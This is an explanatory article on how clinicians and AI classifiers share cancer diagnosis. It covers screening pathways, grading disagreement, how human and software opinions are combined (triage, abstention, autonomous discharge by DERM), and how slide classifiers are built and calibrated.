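# AI-assisted tumour characterisation: how clinicians and software share the diagnosis, and why the arrangement is accepted

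## How a tumour is characterised, and where software enters

Tumour characterisation is the part of cancer diagnosis in which clinicians determine whether a suspicious growth is benign or malignant, which type of cancer it is, how abnormal it looks under the microscope (its grade), which molecular class it belongs to and how it is likely to behave. Treatment depends on the answers. Radiologists do some of this work on scans, and pathologists do most of it on tissue. Software now helps clinicians analyse scans, tissue slides, endoscopy video and molecular data. Much of this software consists of classifiers, which assign an image or sample to a class or give it a score. Usually a clinician reviews the output and makes the diagnosis.

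The route to a diagnosis varies by cancer and country. Breast screening in England is a good example because its rules are public and detailed.

### From a mammogram to a treatment plan

A woman of 60 with no symptoms attends for a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two people read her images independently of any decision about treatment. *Breast screening pathway requirements* makes this double reading mandatory for every screening examination. If the two readers cannot agree whether to recall her, the case goes to arbitration, the term used in Public Health England's *Arbitration guidance*. According to *Breast screening*, the programme's guidance on image reading, an arbitrator working alone must be a third reader at consultant level. She is recalled only if the readers agree on it or arbitration results in a recall, a condition also found in NHS England's *Faster diagnostic pathways*.

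Most women recalled after breast screening do not have cancer. At the assessment clinic, a "responsible assessor" takes charge of each woman's case. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, updated in January 2026, requires the assessor to be an accredited breast radiologist, a consultant radiographer or a breast clinician. The team examines the woman and takes further images, usually including ultrasound. If the assessor sees no need for a biopsy, a second responsible assessor must review the case before final sign-off. If ultrasound confirms a solid mass without the typical features of a harmless one, the team takes a core biopsy, using a wide needle, normally guided by ultrasound, to remove a sample of tissue.

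Imaging alone often cannot show whether a finding is malignant. For example, benign and malignant calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium, are hard to tell apart on a mammogram, so the team takes a tissue sample from any that might be malignant.

The tissue goes to a pathologist, who decides whether it contains cancer and, if so, of what type and grade. For breast cancer the usual system is the Nottingham grade, from 1 to 3, which combines how far the cells still form glands, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing. A second pathologist may also look, but the arrangement is looser than for mammograms. The Royal College of Pathologists (2016), in guidance it has since archived, said that diagnosis from tissue is "not an exact science" and that referral to a colleague is normal practice. Elsewhere the College distinguishes double reporting, in which two pathologists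 report a case jointly with all the slides in front of them, from a review of slides after the report has gone out.

How often a second pathologist reviews a biopsy depends on the hospital. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, followed prostate biopsies at three specialist centres in England. Before the software was introduced, pathologists at one centre obtained a further opinion on 25 of 303 cases, about 8%. Another centre re-reported every case for its specialists' meeting. The grade on a biopsy report may therefore rest on one person's judgement until the meeting, whereas a second reader is compulsory for every screening mammogram.

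Molecular tests come next. In breast cancer the laboratory stains the tissue for the oestrogen receptor, which indicates whether hormone-blocking drugs may work, and for HER2, a protein that certain other drugs target. NHS England now counts receptor status as part of the diagnosis and wants it within 28 days of referral, because doctors can no longer plan treatment adequately without it. An unclear HER2 stain can require a test on the HER2 gene, which may add a week.

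Every woman who has had a needle biopsy is then discussed at the multidisciplinary meeting, which takes place at least weekly and is known in the United States as a tumour board. Its members compare the images, the clinical examination and the pathology, and if these do not agree they must act, for instance by repeating the biopsy. A benign result from a mass that looked malignant therefore does not by itself close the case, because the needle may have missed its target.

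Not everyone in the meeting can read the others' raw data. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues point out in *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* (2025) that members talk in shared summaries such as tumour site, stage and grade, alongside facts about the patient such as age and frailty. Specialists in other fields can therefore challenge the reasoning, but a radiologist or surgeon will usually take the grade as given. Banerji and colleagues add that time pressure, decision fatigue and group politics can make a meeting's decisions worse.

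Clinicians at the meeting recommend a treatment, but the patient makes the choice. One man in the prostate study had his cancer grade lowered on review, which made active surveillance (regular monitoring, with treatment only if the cancer progresses) an option, but he chose hormone therapy and radiotherapy.

### Detection and characterisation

Software can help at almost all of these steps. It can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, estimate whether a lump on a scan is malignant, point the pathologist to a focus of cancer on a slide, propose a grade, or count stained cells. Some of these uses are already routine. *A bottom-up initiated digital external quality assessment scheme* (Rask, Olofsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Swedish pathology laboratories use AI to help score Ki67, a marker of dividing cells.

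These uses divide into detection, which means finding a suspicious growth, and characterisation, which means deciding what it is. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* (Koh, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, treats the two separately. It lists mammography screening and the search for lung nodules under detection. Under diagnosis and classification, it lists sorting brain tumours into types, where taking tissue is invasive and may not capture a mixed tumour, and classifying pancreatic cysts, which look alike on scans but have different outcomes. The two can overlap. A mammogram reader who dismisses a harmless-looking shadow has characterised it, and some products do both jobs, such as the program in the prostate study, which highlights suspicious tissue and suggests a grade.

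The distinction between detection and characterisation matters because much of the strongest evidence on clinicians working with software comes from screening, which is mostly detection. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations and a study of tens of thousands in routine screening. A Swedish randomised trial also concerned screening. The experiments on diagnosis in the same review are far smaller. In one, 30 readers judged 120 chest X-rays, and in another, 61 readers judged 360 prostate MRI examinations. Browning and colleagues studied 1,613 biopsy cases, of which pathologists reported 1,049 using the software.

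Good results in screening do not automatically carry over to tumour characterisation. A screening reader chooses between recall and no recall, nearly everyone examined is healthy, and a clinic can correct a false alarm with ultrasound and needle biopsy. A pathologist assigning a grade has several answers to choose from, and a wrong one can lead directly to the wrong treatment. Grades are also harder to check afterwards. A missed cancer may become apparent within a few years, whereas the correct grade of a borderline tumour depends largely on the judgement of other pathologists.

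### Why specialists disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two pathologists would match on 50% of cases by chance and actually match on 80%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

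In 2023, Swedish and Norwegian departments graded the same six breast tumours on digital slides, and Rask and colleagues found a kappa of 0.64 between laboratories. Agreement was best for grade 3 (0.79) and worst for grade 2 (0.55). The overall kappa in the 2021 round was 0.50, and they present the rise as an improvement. It may be, but the two rounds used different tumours and only a handful in each, so the choice of cases could account for part of the rise. More telling, the experts who chose the 2023 tumours accepted two different grades as correct for two of the six.

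A difference in grade can change the treatment. Under the Swedish guidelines that Rask and colleagues cite, a woman whose tumour has oestrogen receptors and is HER2-negative is offered chemotherapy if the tumour is grade 3 and is recommended hormone treatment alone if it is grade 1.

Tumours vary continuously but are sorted into distinct categories, so pathologists' disagreements cluster near the boundaries, and carelessness explains little of them. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, most discrepancies fell between neighbouring patterns of the Gleason system, the standard scheme for grading prostate cancer. Early disease is also harder to classify. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, an expert panel reached no majority verdict on 33% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, compared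 with under 3.5% of thicker ones. Pathologists also sometimes change their own readings. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, they scored the same lung samples on two days for a protein that helps to select patients for immunotherapy, and at the 50% cut-off, 8.6% of the second readings reversed the first.

Help from software is welcome partly because a classifier does not tire and will normally return the same score when run twice on the same digital file. The workload is also growing. NHS England counted more than 487,000 urgent referrals for suspected breast cancer in 2022/23 and acknowledges a shortage of staff. Prostate pathologists face more biopsies and longer reports. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* describes international guidelines that now call for them to record tumour length, percentage involvement and other measurements for every core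 of tissue.

*Pattern-Anchored Diagnosis of Oral Epithelial Dysplasia*, a position paper on precancerous changes in the mouth, warns that better agreement between observers does not by itself mean better prediction of what the disease will do. Disagreement among pathologists also affects software, which often learns from grades they assigned. In the prostate study, the software's agreement with the reporting pathologist on grade was 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at another. The study's own pathologists had reached 0.63 among themselves in a separate exercise.

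### Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alarms that are right

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with cancer who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without cancer who test negative. For a classifier that gives a score, both depend on the threshold for calling a result positive. Lowering the threshold detects more cancers but also produces more false positives.

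Clinicians can't judge how far to trust a particular alarm from sensitivity and specificity alone. They also need the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, which depends heavily on how common cancer is among the people tested. The negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are right. The table shows one invented test, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, used in two places.

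| | Clinic: 1,000 lesions, 200 malignant | Screening: 10,000 people, 60 with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 180 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 6 |
| False alarms | 160 | 1,988 |
| Correctly cleared | 640 | 7,952 |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 2.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 99.9% |

In both settings, an alarm multiplies the odds of cancer by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. In the clinic the odds start at 200 to 800 and rise to a little better than even. In screening they start at 60 to 9,940, so they remain low even after an alarm. A clinician who reviews the alarms would see roughly one false alarm for each true one in the clinic and about 37 in screening. In practice sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the settings, because the cancers in a clinic are often larger and more obvious than those in a screening population.

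Where most patients have cancer, the software's all-clears tend to be less reliable than its alarms. At one hospital in the prostate study, in the phase when pathologists made their diagnosis before seeing the software's output, 204 of its 220 alarms were correct (93%), compared with 23 of its 30 all-clears (77%). All seven misses were lesions in an uncertain category, not definite cancers. Browning and colleagues judged the software against the final report, which the pathologist signed after seeing its output, so these figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

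### Clinician and software together

Human–machine teaming means that a clinician and software each contribute to one diagnosis under stated rules. The software might look first, look second or only take measurements. The hope is that the two make different mistakes. People overlook things when they are tired or distracted, while software tends to fail on images unlike those it learned from, or when the answer depends on the patient's history. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* explains that these errors overlap only in part, so each side can catch some of the other's if their roles are clear. Poorly designed teaming can lose this advantage.

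"Clinician in the loop" means only that no software result affects a patient until a clinician has reviewed it. On a prostate scan, for example, the software may outline a lesion and attach a risk score, and the radiologist accepts or overrides both. The rule fits easily into cancer diagnosis, where readers already work in pairs and the final diagnosis often depends on a tissue sample, but it doesn't specify how carefully the clinician must review the software's result.

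Anyone who has to set up or judge such an arrangement needs to know how the clinician and the software share the work, how to check whether patients are better off for it, and why people accept it. The clinician's presence is the obvious reason, but people may also trust the arrangement because of biopsies, second readers and weekly meetings, which protected patients long before the software arrived.

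## Dividing the work between the software and the clinician

A hospital that wants clinicians and software to share a diagnosis should start from the software's intended use, which is the maker's formal statement of who uses it, on which patients and for which decision. All later testing depends on this statement, including which patients a study should recruit and which errors matter most.

Two programs that analyse pictures of skin lesions divide the work differently. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, covers DERM but excludes Moleanalyzer pro. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, decides whether an adult with an urgent GP referral needs further assessment by a dermatologist. Moleanalyzer pro is meant to help a clinician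 decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion. A wrong all-clear from DERM can send a patient with melanoma home, whereas a clinician using Moleanalyzer pro still decides about the biopsy and can disregard the program's result. Good figures for one use therefore do not establish that a program is safe in the other.

DERM's intended use also excludes lesions under hair, on the palms, soles or mucous membranes, and around the nails. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, so a hospital using DERM needs another route for those patients.

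### Showing the result during or after the clinician's reading

The simplest arrangement is to show the clinician the software's result during the examination. During a colonoscopy, endoscopists often find polyps of 5 mm or less. Some are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, and many others are harmless. Software can analyse the live video and display a prediction beside the polyp within seconds. The endoscopist can check the prediction against the polyp's surface and blood vessels, look again from another angle or, if in doubt, remove the polyp and send it to a pathologist.

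If the endoscopist acts on a polyp's appearance alone, pathology no longer provides that last check. Specialists have proposed doing this for tiny polyps, either by removing and discarding them without a pathology report or by leaving the harmless ones in place. For the second option, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has asked for a negative predictive value (the share of "harmless" verdicts that are right) of at least 90%, and only in the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last parts of the bowel, where tiny polyps are more often harmless. The location matters because the negative predictive value falls as the proportion of adenomas rises. Suppose that endoscopist and software together recognise 90% of adenomas and 80% of harmless polyps. Their "harmless" verdicts are right 95% of the time if 30% of tiny polyps are adenomas, but only 84% of the time, below the society's threshold,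 if 60% are.

Showing the software's result immediately saves time, but the clinician then has no independent opinion to compare with it. Clinicians can instead commit to an answer before seeing the result. They did this in one phase of the English prostate study, which made every disagreement visible.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a larger example, a mammography screening service in which software examined the images after two readers had finished. If both readers had cleared a woman but the software flagged her, an arbitrator looked again. The service found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls, and 83% of the additional cancers were invasive. This arrangement let clinicians check everything, but it saved them no reading. The software could only add alarms, so it could not correct a false alarm that the readers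 had raised.

### Combining two opinions

How much the software adds depends on the rule for combining its answer with the clinician's and on whether the two tend to miss the same cancers.

Suppose the clinician has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and the software has 0.85 for both. Assume first that their errors are independent, meaning that the software is no more likely to miss a cancer because the clinician missed it. If either may raise the alarm, the pair misses a cancer only when both miss it:

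Sensitivity = 1 − (0.20 × 0.15) = 0.97

A healthy patient is cleared only if both the software and the clinician clear her, so specificity is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If both must call a case positive for it to count as positive, sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and specificity is 1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.985.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a small or faint tumour is hard for both the clinician and the software to detect. If the software misses half of the cancers that the clinician misses, the pair misses 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 of all cancers, and sensitivity under the "either" rule is 0.90. The table shows the results for a clinic with 1,000 lesions, 200 of them malignant.

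| Who can raise the alarm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | 40 | 80 |
| Software alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 30 | 120 |
| Either, independent errors | 0.97 | 0.765 | 6 | 188 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 0.68 | 0.985 | 64 | 12 |
| Either, half of the clinician's misses shared | 0.90 | 0.765 | 20 | 188 |

When the software and the clinician tend to miss the same cancers, the number the pair overlooks rises from 6 to 20, while the number of false alarms stays the same. In the worst case, the clinician also misses every cancer the software misses, and the pair's sensitivity is 0.85, no better than the software's alone. To predict how a pair will perform, a hospital therefore needs to know how often both are wrong about the same patient, as well as how accurate each is alone.

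These rules also assume that the clinician's and the software's answers both count automatically. When the clinician sees the software's result before deciding, the outcome depends on which alarms the clinician accepts, and it can fall between the outcomes of the two rules or outside that range.

### Sorting cases into lighter and heavier review

Software can save work by determining how much human attention each case receives. In one simulation in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, the software served as second reader of a mammogram only when it agreed with the first human reader. Otherwise, a second person read the images. This reduced second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. The main weakness of this arrangement is that nobody looks again when the first reader and the software miss the same cancer.

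A milder version, used in a Swedish trial, gives low-risk examinations one reader and high-risk examinations two, so every woman still has a human reader. Other plans, also called triage, go further. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations whose investigators proposed that the software read first and that radiologists see only the examinations it scores as high-risk. The investigators estimated from past examinations that this could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

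In Norway two radiologists read each woman's images, so a programme that kept one reader for every woman could save at most half of the reading. A saving of 70% means that many women's images would have no human reader. Radiologists could discover the software's mistakes on those images only if they audited a sample or if a cancer appeared later. The estimate is also retrospective, based on images that radiologists had read under the existing rules.

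### Answering only when confident

A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low. Surgeons now use software of this kind while operating on brain tumours.

The surgeon needs to know the tumour type because it affects how much tissue to remove. Removing all visible tumour improves survival for some childhood tumours, but for others it adds little benefit and risks damaging the brain. During the operation, surgeons usually rely on frozen section, in which a pathologist examines a quickly frozen slice of tissue, but this can be inconclusive and is occasionally wrong. DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA, distinguishes tumour types more finely, but the standard laboratory test for it takes several days.

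*Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* (Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster method. The surgeon takes a sample about 5 mm across. Laboratory staff extract its DNA in roughly 20 minutes and run it through a portable sequencer that also detects methylation. In the time available, the sequencer covers only 0.5–4% of the sites that the standard test measures, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The team therefore trained a classifier called Sturgeon on more than 36 million simulated short runs, generated from 2,801 reference profiles. It reports a tumour class only if its confidence score, calibrated to match how often it is right, reaches 0.95.

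The effect of abstaining is clearest in a public dataset of 415 sequencing runs. If Sturgeon classified every run, it would get 383 right and 32 wrong. With the threshold at 0.95, it classified 252 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and left 155 (37%) unclassified. Four of the eight errors came from repeated runs on one sample. The threshold removed three-quarters of the errors but withheld 131 answers that would have been correct.

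Vermeulen and colleagues ran the Sturgeon classifier during 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals, without passing the results to the treating teams. It gave 18 answers, all correct, and abstained seven times. Eighteen answers are too few to establish a low error rate, because a classifier with a 15% error rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting them all right. The abstentions were concentrated in difficult cases, such as samples with few tumour cells and a tumour type missing from the reference data. Pathologists may find some of these cases hard too, so the software may not help them where they need it most.

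The pathologist can compare Sturgeon's result with the cells under the microscope, the scan, the tumour's location and the patient's history. In two of the operations, frozen section suggested an ependymoma and Sturgeon independently classified the tumour as an ependymoma subtype, which the standard test later confirmed. Because the classifier and the pathologist use different properties of the tissue, they should share fewer errors than two readers of the same image. Both still depend on the surgeon sampling the right place.

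The method has since entered clinical use. *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy* (Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works at the Princess Máxima Center, a Dutch children's cancer hospital. The surgeon sends tissue as soon as the tumour is exposed and carries on operating. The pathologist combines the frozen section with the sequencing result, and the surgeon uses this diagnosis to decide how much tumour to remove near critical structures. In one case, frozen section favoured an aggressive tumour called AT/RT but could not exclude a form of medulloblastoma. Sequencing also pointed to AT/RT, which supported removing as much of the tumour as was safe.

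Eelkman Rooda and colleagues write that, in early studies, such results changed the surgical plan in about 10–20% of cases. Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues report in *How ‘Sturgeon’ guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology* that using the software was associated with fewer repeat operations. Much of this evidence comes from the group that developed Sturgeon, and the association does not prove that the software caused the reduction. Even a correct classification may not settle how much tumour to remove, because there is limited evidence on how much removal helps patients in each subgroup of medulloblastoma. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues also worry that the software could be widely adopted before there is enough evidence for it, and that a controlled trial would then no longer be possible.

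*Prospective, multicenter validation of a platform for rapid molecular profiling* (2025) covers Rapid-CNS2, another system like Sturgeon. It provides methylation and chromosome results within 30 minutes during surgery. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, a review of a group of adult brain tumours, supports using these methods alongside frozen section but not in place of it.

### Clearing some patients without a clinician

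DERM can be used autonomously, meaning that its result settles a step of care for some patients without a clinician's review. A member of staff photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns the lesion to a type. If it has features of several types, DERM assigns it to the most serious. A dermatologist remotely reviews every lesion labelled as cancer or pre-cancer. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign can leave the urgent pathway without this review, with advice on what changes to watch for.

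In May 2025, NICE recommended using DERM for three years, on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence and monitor DERM's accuracy. NICE's committee had at first recommended only further research, but a panel considering objections decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

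NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to obtain informed consent and to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician also reviews the cases DERM would discharge. Hospitals can move to autonomous use once they are confident in their local procedures. For people with black or brown skin, both bodies want a clinician to review cases throughout the three years. One of the main studies included nobody with black skin, and in another only 1% of participants had black skin.

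Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make clinical decisions "without oversight". That can be true of an individual discharge, but not of the service as a whole, which must monitor DERM's performance under NICE's conditions.

In company data from NHS services, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. In a separate study, its sensitivity was 94%, compared with 97% for dermatologists working from images. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than the dermatologists, because the margins of error overlap. However, DERM's margin in that study ran from about 85% to 98%, and the study did not test whether the two methods were equivalent, so DERM could still be more or less sensitive than the dermatologists.

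The second read follows the "either" rule, because a patient is discharged only if DERM and the reviewer agree. NICE's assessors estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, missing 20 cancers in every 1,000 instead of 50. The gain would be larger if DERM and the reviewers made independent errors. A reviewer who caught 97% of the cancers DERM missed would raise the combined sensitivity above 99.8%, but the estimate implies that reviewers catch about three in five. These figures come from different sources, but they suggest that many of the cancers DERM misses are also difficult for people to detect.

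A second read also reduces the time saved. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40–50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Since only about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, most of those patients probably did not have cancer. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, and a review that reversed nearly half of those discharges would remove much of the benefit. DERM costs £30 per referral, and a review by the company's own dermatologist adds £17.

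Without the second read, dermatologists see the software's false alarms but learn about a miss only if the patient returns, a later record shows the cancer or the hospital audits discharged cases. DERM also recognises only a limited set of benign lesions, so a discharged patient with an inflammatory skin disease may join a non-urgent waiting list undiagnosed, whereas a dermatologist might have diagnosed it at the first appointment.

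### When the clinician cannot verify the score

A clinician may review a result without being able to check it. ArteraAI Prostate, a test from the American company Artera, uses digital images of a man's biopsy and clinical facts such as his age and PSA, a blood marker, to estimate how likely his cancer is to spread or kill him. The estimate helps doctors decide how intensively to treat the cancer. The test's developers trained it on slides from randomised trials that had followed men for years.

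A pathologist can check a doubtful grade by looking at the glands again, or a doubtful Ki67 score by recounting the cells. They cannot check this score the same way, because they cannot see a man's future risk of metastasis on the slide. The pathologist can confirm that the slide belongs to the right man, contains tumour and is in focus. The treating doctor can check the PSA value and whether the patient fits the intended use.

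Comparing the score with the grade and stage is less informative than it seems, because the score is useful mainly where it differs from them, and in those cases the doctor cannot tell by inspection which is right. One patient's outcome does not show this either, since an estimated risk of 10% may have been sound even if the cancer spread. Only follow-up of many men with similar scores can show whether the test is accurate, so the doctor has to rely on published studies of groups.

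### Choosing an arrangement

The first consideration is how much harm a missed cancer would do. Where it could be fatal and a false alarm leads only to another scan or a biopsy, it makes sense to follow up any case that either the clinician or the software flags. Requiring agreement is better suited to decisions where acting wrongly does serious harm. A surgeon considering a risky extra resection, for example, has good reason to want both frozen section and sequencing to support it.

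The time available limits how the software and the clinician can divide the work. An endoscopist has seconds with each polyp, which favours showing the prediction on the screen, although asking for a quick unaided opinion first would preserve some independence. A brain operation allows perhaps 90 minutes. The software can decline to give an answer there because the surgeon can fall back on the frozen section. Pathologists reporting biopsies usually have longer, so they can record their own diagnosis before they see the software's.

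When a biopsy follows every alarm, the pathologist corrects most false alarms before treatment, but patients who are cleared usually have no biopsy. Leaving a polyp in place or discharging a skin lesion on DERM's assessment is safe only if the all-clear is right. Arrangements that clear patients therefore need planned follow-up or regular audits of cleared cases, even when their alarms are well checked. With a prognostic score, the biopsy has already taken place and cannot confirm the prediction. This is a reason to weigh the score alongside grade, stage and PSA rather than let it decide treatment alone.

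## Building the classifier and testing it alone

Before a hospital decides how clinicians should use a classifier, it needs to know how often the classifier is right on its own. Developers measure this by running it on cases with an established diagnosis and comparing its answers with those diagnoses. A separate reader study is needed to test whether clinicians do better with its help.

### From a slide to a score

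A scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a neural network to process as one image, so the software cuts the tissue into small square tiles. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are usually tens of thousands of tiles per slide. An encoder, which is a neural network trained on many tissue images, turns each tile into a list of at least several hundred numbers. Tiles that look alike get similar lists. The individual numbers rarely correspond to a feature a pathologist would name, such as the size of the nuclei.

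The classifier then has to reduce thousands of lists to one. A plain average works badly, because a small cancer may occupy a few tiles out of 30,000 and the healthy tiles swamp it. Many systems instead use attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on what each tile contains:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here hₖ is the list of numbers for tile k, aₖ is the tile's weight, and sₖ is a relevance score that the classifier calculates from the list, commonly as sₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ). The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Training adjusts w and V until the final answers match the diagnoses of the training slides as closely as possible. Training needs only one diagnosis per slide, so nobody has to outline the tumours by hand.

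Take an invented slide with three tiles and two numbers per tile, where only tile 3 contains cancer.

| Tile | Numbers from the encoder | Relevance score s | exp(s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 |

The pooled list is 0.79 and 0.20, close to that of the cancerous tile. The last step converts these two values, z₁ and z₂, into a score between 0 and 1. If training has produced the rule 1 / (1 + exp(−(6z₁ − 2z₂ − 2))), the slide scores 0.91, and with a threshold of 0.5 the software reports cancer. A plain average of the three tiles would give 0.40 and 0.53. The slide would then score 0.34, and the software would miss the cancer.

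Classifiers for scans sometimes start from measurements of the tumour. *Radiomics-Conditioned Modulation of RenalCLIP Features for Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma Classification* (2026) combines an encoder's output with measurements of the shape and texture of a kidney tumour that someone has outlined on CT.

### What pretrained models changed

Developers once had to train much of this system from scratch for each diagnostic question, using slides that pathologists had labelled. They can now start from a pathology foundation model, an encoder trained on millions of unlabelled tiles. One way to train it is to hide part of an image and have the network fill it in. For a new question, developers may then need to train only the pooling and the last step, which takes far fewer labelled slides.

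These encoders need a lot of computing time. Cai and colleagues tested Virchow2, a leading model, on one graphics card, and it processed about 17 slides an hour. At that rate, a large hospital producing 3,000 slides a day would need some 175 hours of computing for each day's slides. TheSAME group's own system, LitePath, has 28 times fewer parameters (the values set in training) and fully encodes only selected tiles. It processed 208 slides an hour on a $249 device. In a comparison of 22 models on 45 groups of patients, the two models effectively tied, with an average rank of 6.56 for LitePath and 6.58 for Virchow2. The speed tests used artificial slides, and LitePath's developers ran the comparison, but the results suggest that a hospital doesn't need to buy the largest model to get comparable accuracy.

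Another line of work changes how software searches the slide. A pathologist looks over a slide at low magnification and zooms in on suspicious areas. Systems that pool tiles rarely model this search, according to AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent agents chart a new path for pathology*. For *Pathology-CoT* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues recorded eight Stanford pathologists examining 137 lymph-node slides from 25 patients with colorectal cancer. They used the places where a pathologist had lingered or zoomed in to train a small program to propose similar regions on new slides. A general-purpose model that handles images and text then describes each region and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis. They called the system Pathology-o3, and a journal version of the paper appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in July 2026.

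According to Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, Pathology-o3 flagged every Stanford slide that contained cancer, and 15.5% of the slides it flagged were negative. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model without the search training, flagged 87.5% of the positive slides, and 53.3% of its flags were wrong. On 321 Swedish slides, Pathology-o3 flagged 97.6% of the positive ones, and 37.1% of its flags were wrong.

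The preprint also gives overall accuracies of 75.4% and 69.4%, which do not fit these figures. The results it lists for other systems imply that 48 of the 128 Stanford slides and 41 of the 321 Swedish slides contained cancer. If Pathology-o3 ran on the same slides, its false alarms would be as follows.

| | Stanford | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slides found | 48 of 48 | 40 of 41 |
| False alarms, from the share of alarms that were wrong | about 9 | about 24 |
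| False alarms, from the overall accuracy | about 32 | about 97 |

Pathology-o3 therefore wrongly flagged either about one in ten cancer-free slides or more than one in three, and a hospital would need to know which before planning its pathologists' time. With either figure, the rate was no higher in Sweden than at Stanford. The share of alarms that were wrong rose from 15.5% at Stanford to 37.1% in Sweden because metastases were rarer among the Swedish slides, so the rise is not evidence that the new scanners made the software less accurate.

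Wang and colleagues did not compare Pathology-o3 with systems that pool tiles, some of which are built for this task. *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty and reduced review of negative lymph nodes by 73.2%. Zhi Huang, who led the work on Pathology-o3, told Live Science that he would not claim it should diagnose on its own.

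### Calibration and the threshold

A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of cancer only if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the lesions that score around 0.8 are malignant. Developers check this by grouping cases with similar scores and counting the cancers in each group. If only 60% of the lesions scoring around 0.8 are malignant, the classifier is overconfident, and developers can correct its scores using a separate set of cases.

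The most commonly reported measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), does not reveal such errors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every malignant case scores higher than every benign one. Halving all the scores would leave the AUC unchanged, but a clinician who read them as probabilities would now underestimate every risk.

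Calibration can also fail when a classifier moves to a new clinic. Suppose its scores are correct in a clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant, and it gives one lesion a score of 0.5. The image has raised the odds of cancer from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1, multiplying them by 4. In a clinic where only 5% of lesions are malignant, the same image raises the odds from about 0.05 (5 to 95) to about 0.21, a probability of 17%. Unless someone adjusts the scores, the software will still display 0.5.

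If the scores are calibrated, a hospital can derive the threshold from the harm each kind of error does. If it considers a missed cancer 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging a lesion with probability p of being cancer is worthwhile when 19p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.05. Clinicians and patients may disagree about the 19, but they can discuss a stated ratio more easily than an unexplained cut-off. Developers must fix the threshold before the final test. If they try several on the test cases and report the best, the classifier will look better than it is.

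### What a heat map shows

Many programs colour the slide to show which tiles received the most weight. In the three-tile example, tile 3 would be bright and the others dark. A pathologist can use this map to find a small focus of cancer that is easy to overlook, or to spot an obvious fault, such as heavy weight on a pen mark or a fold in the tissue.

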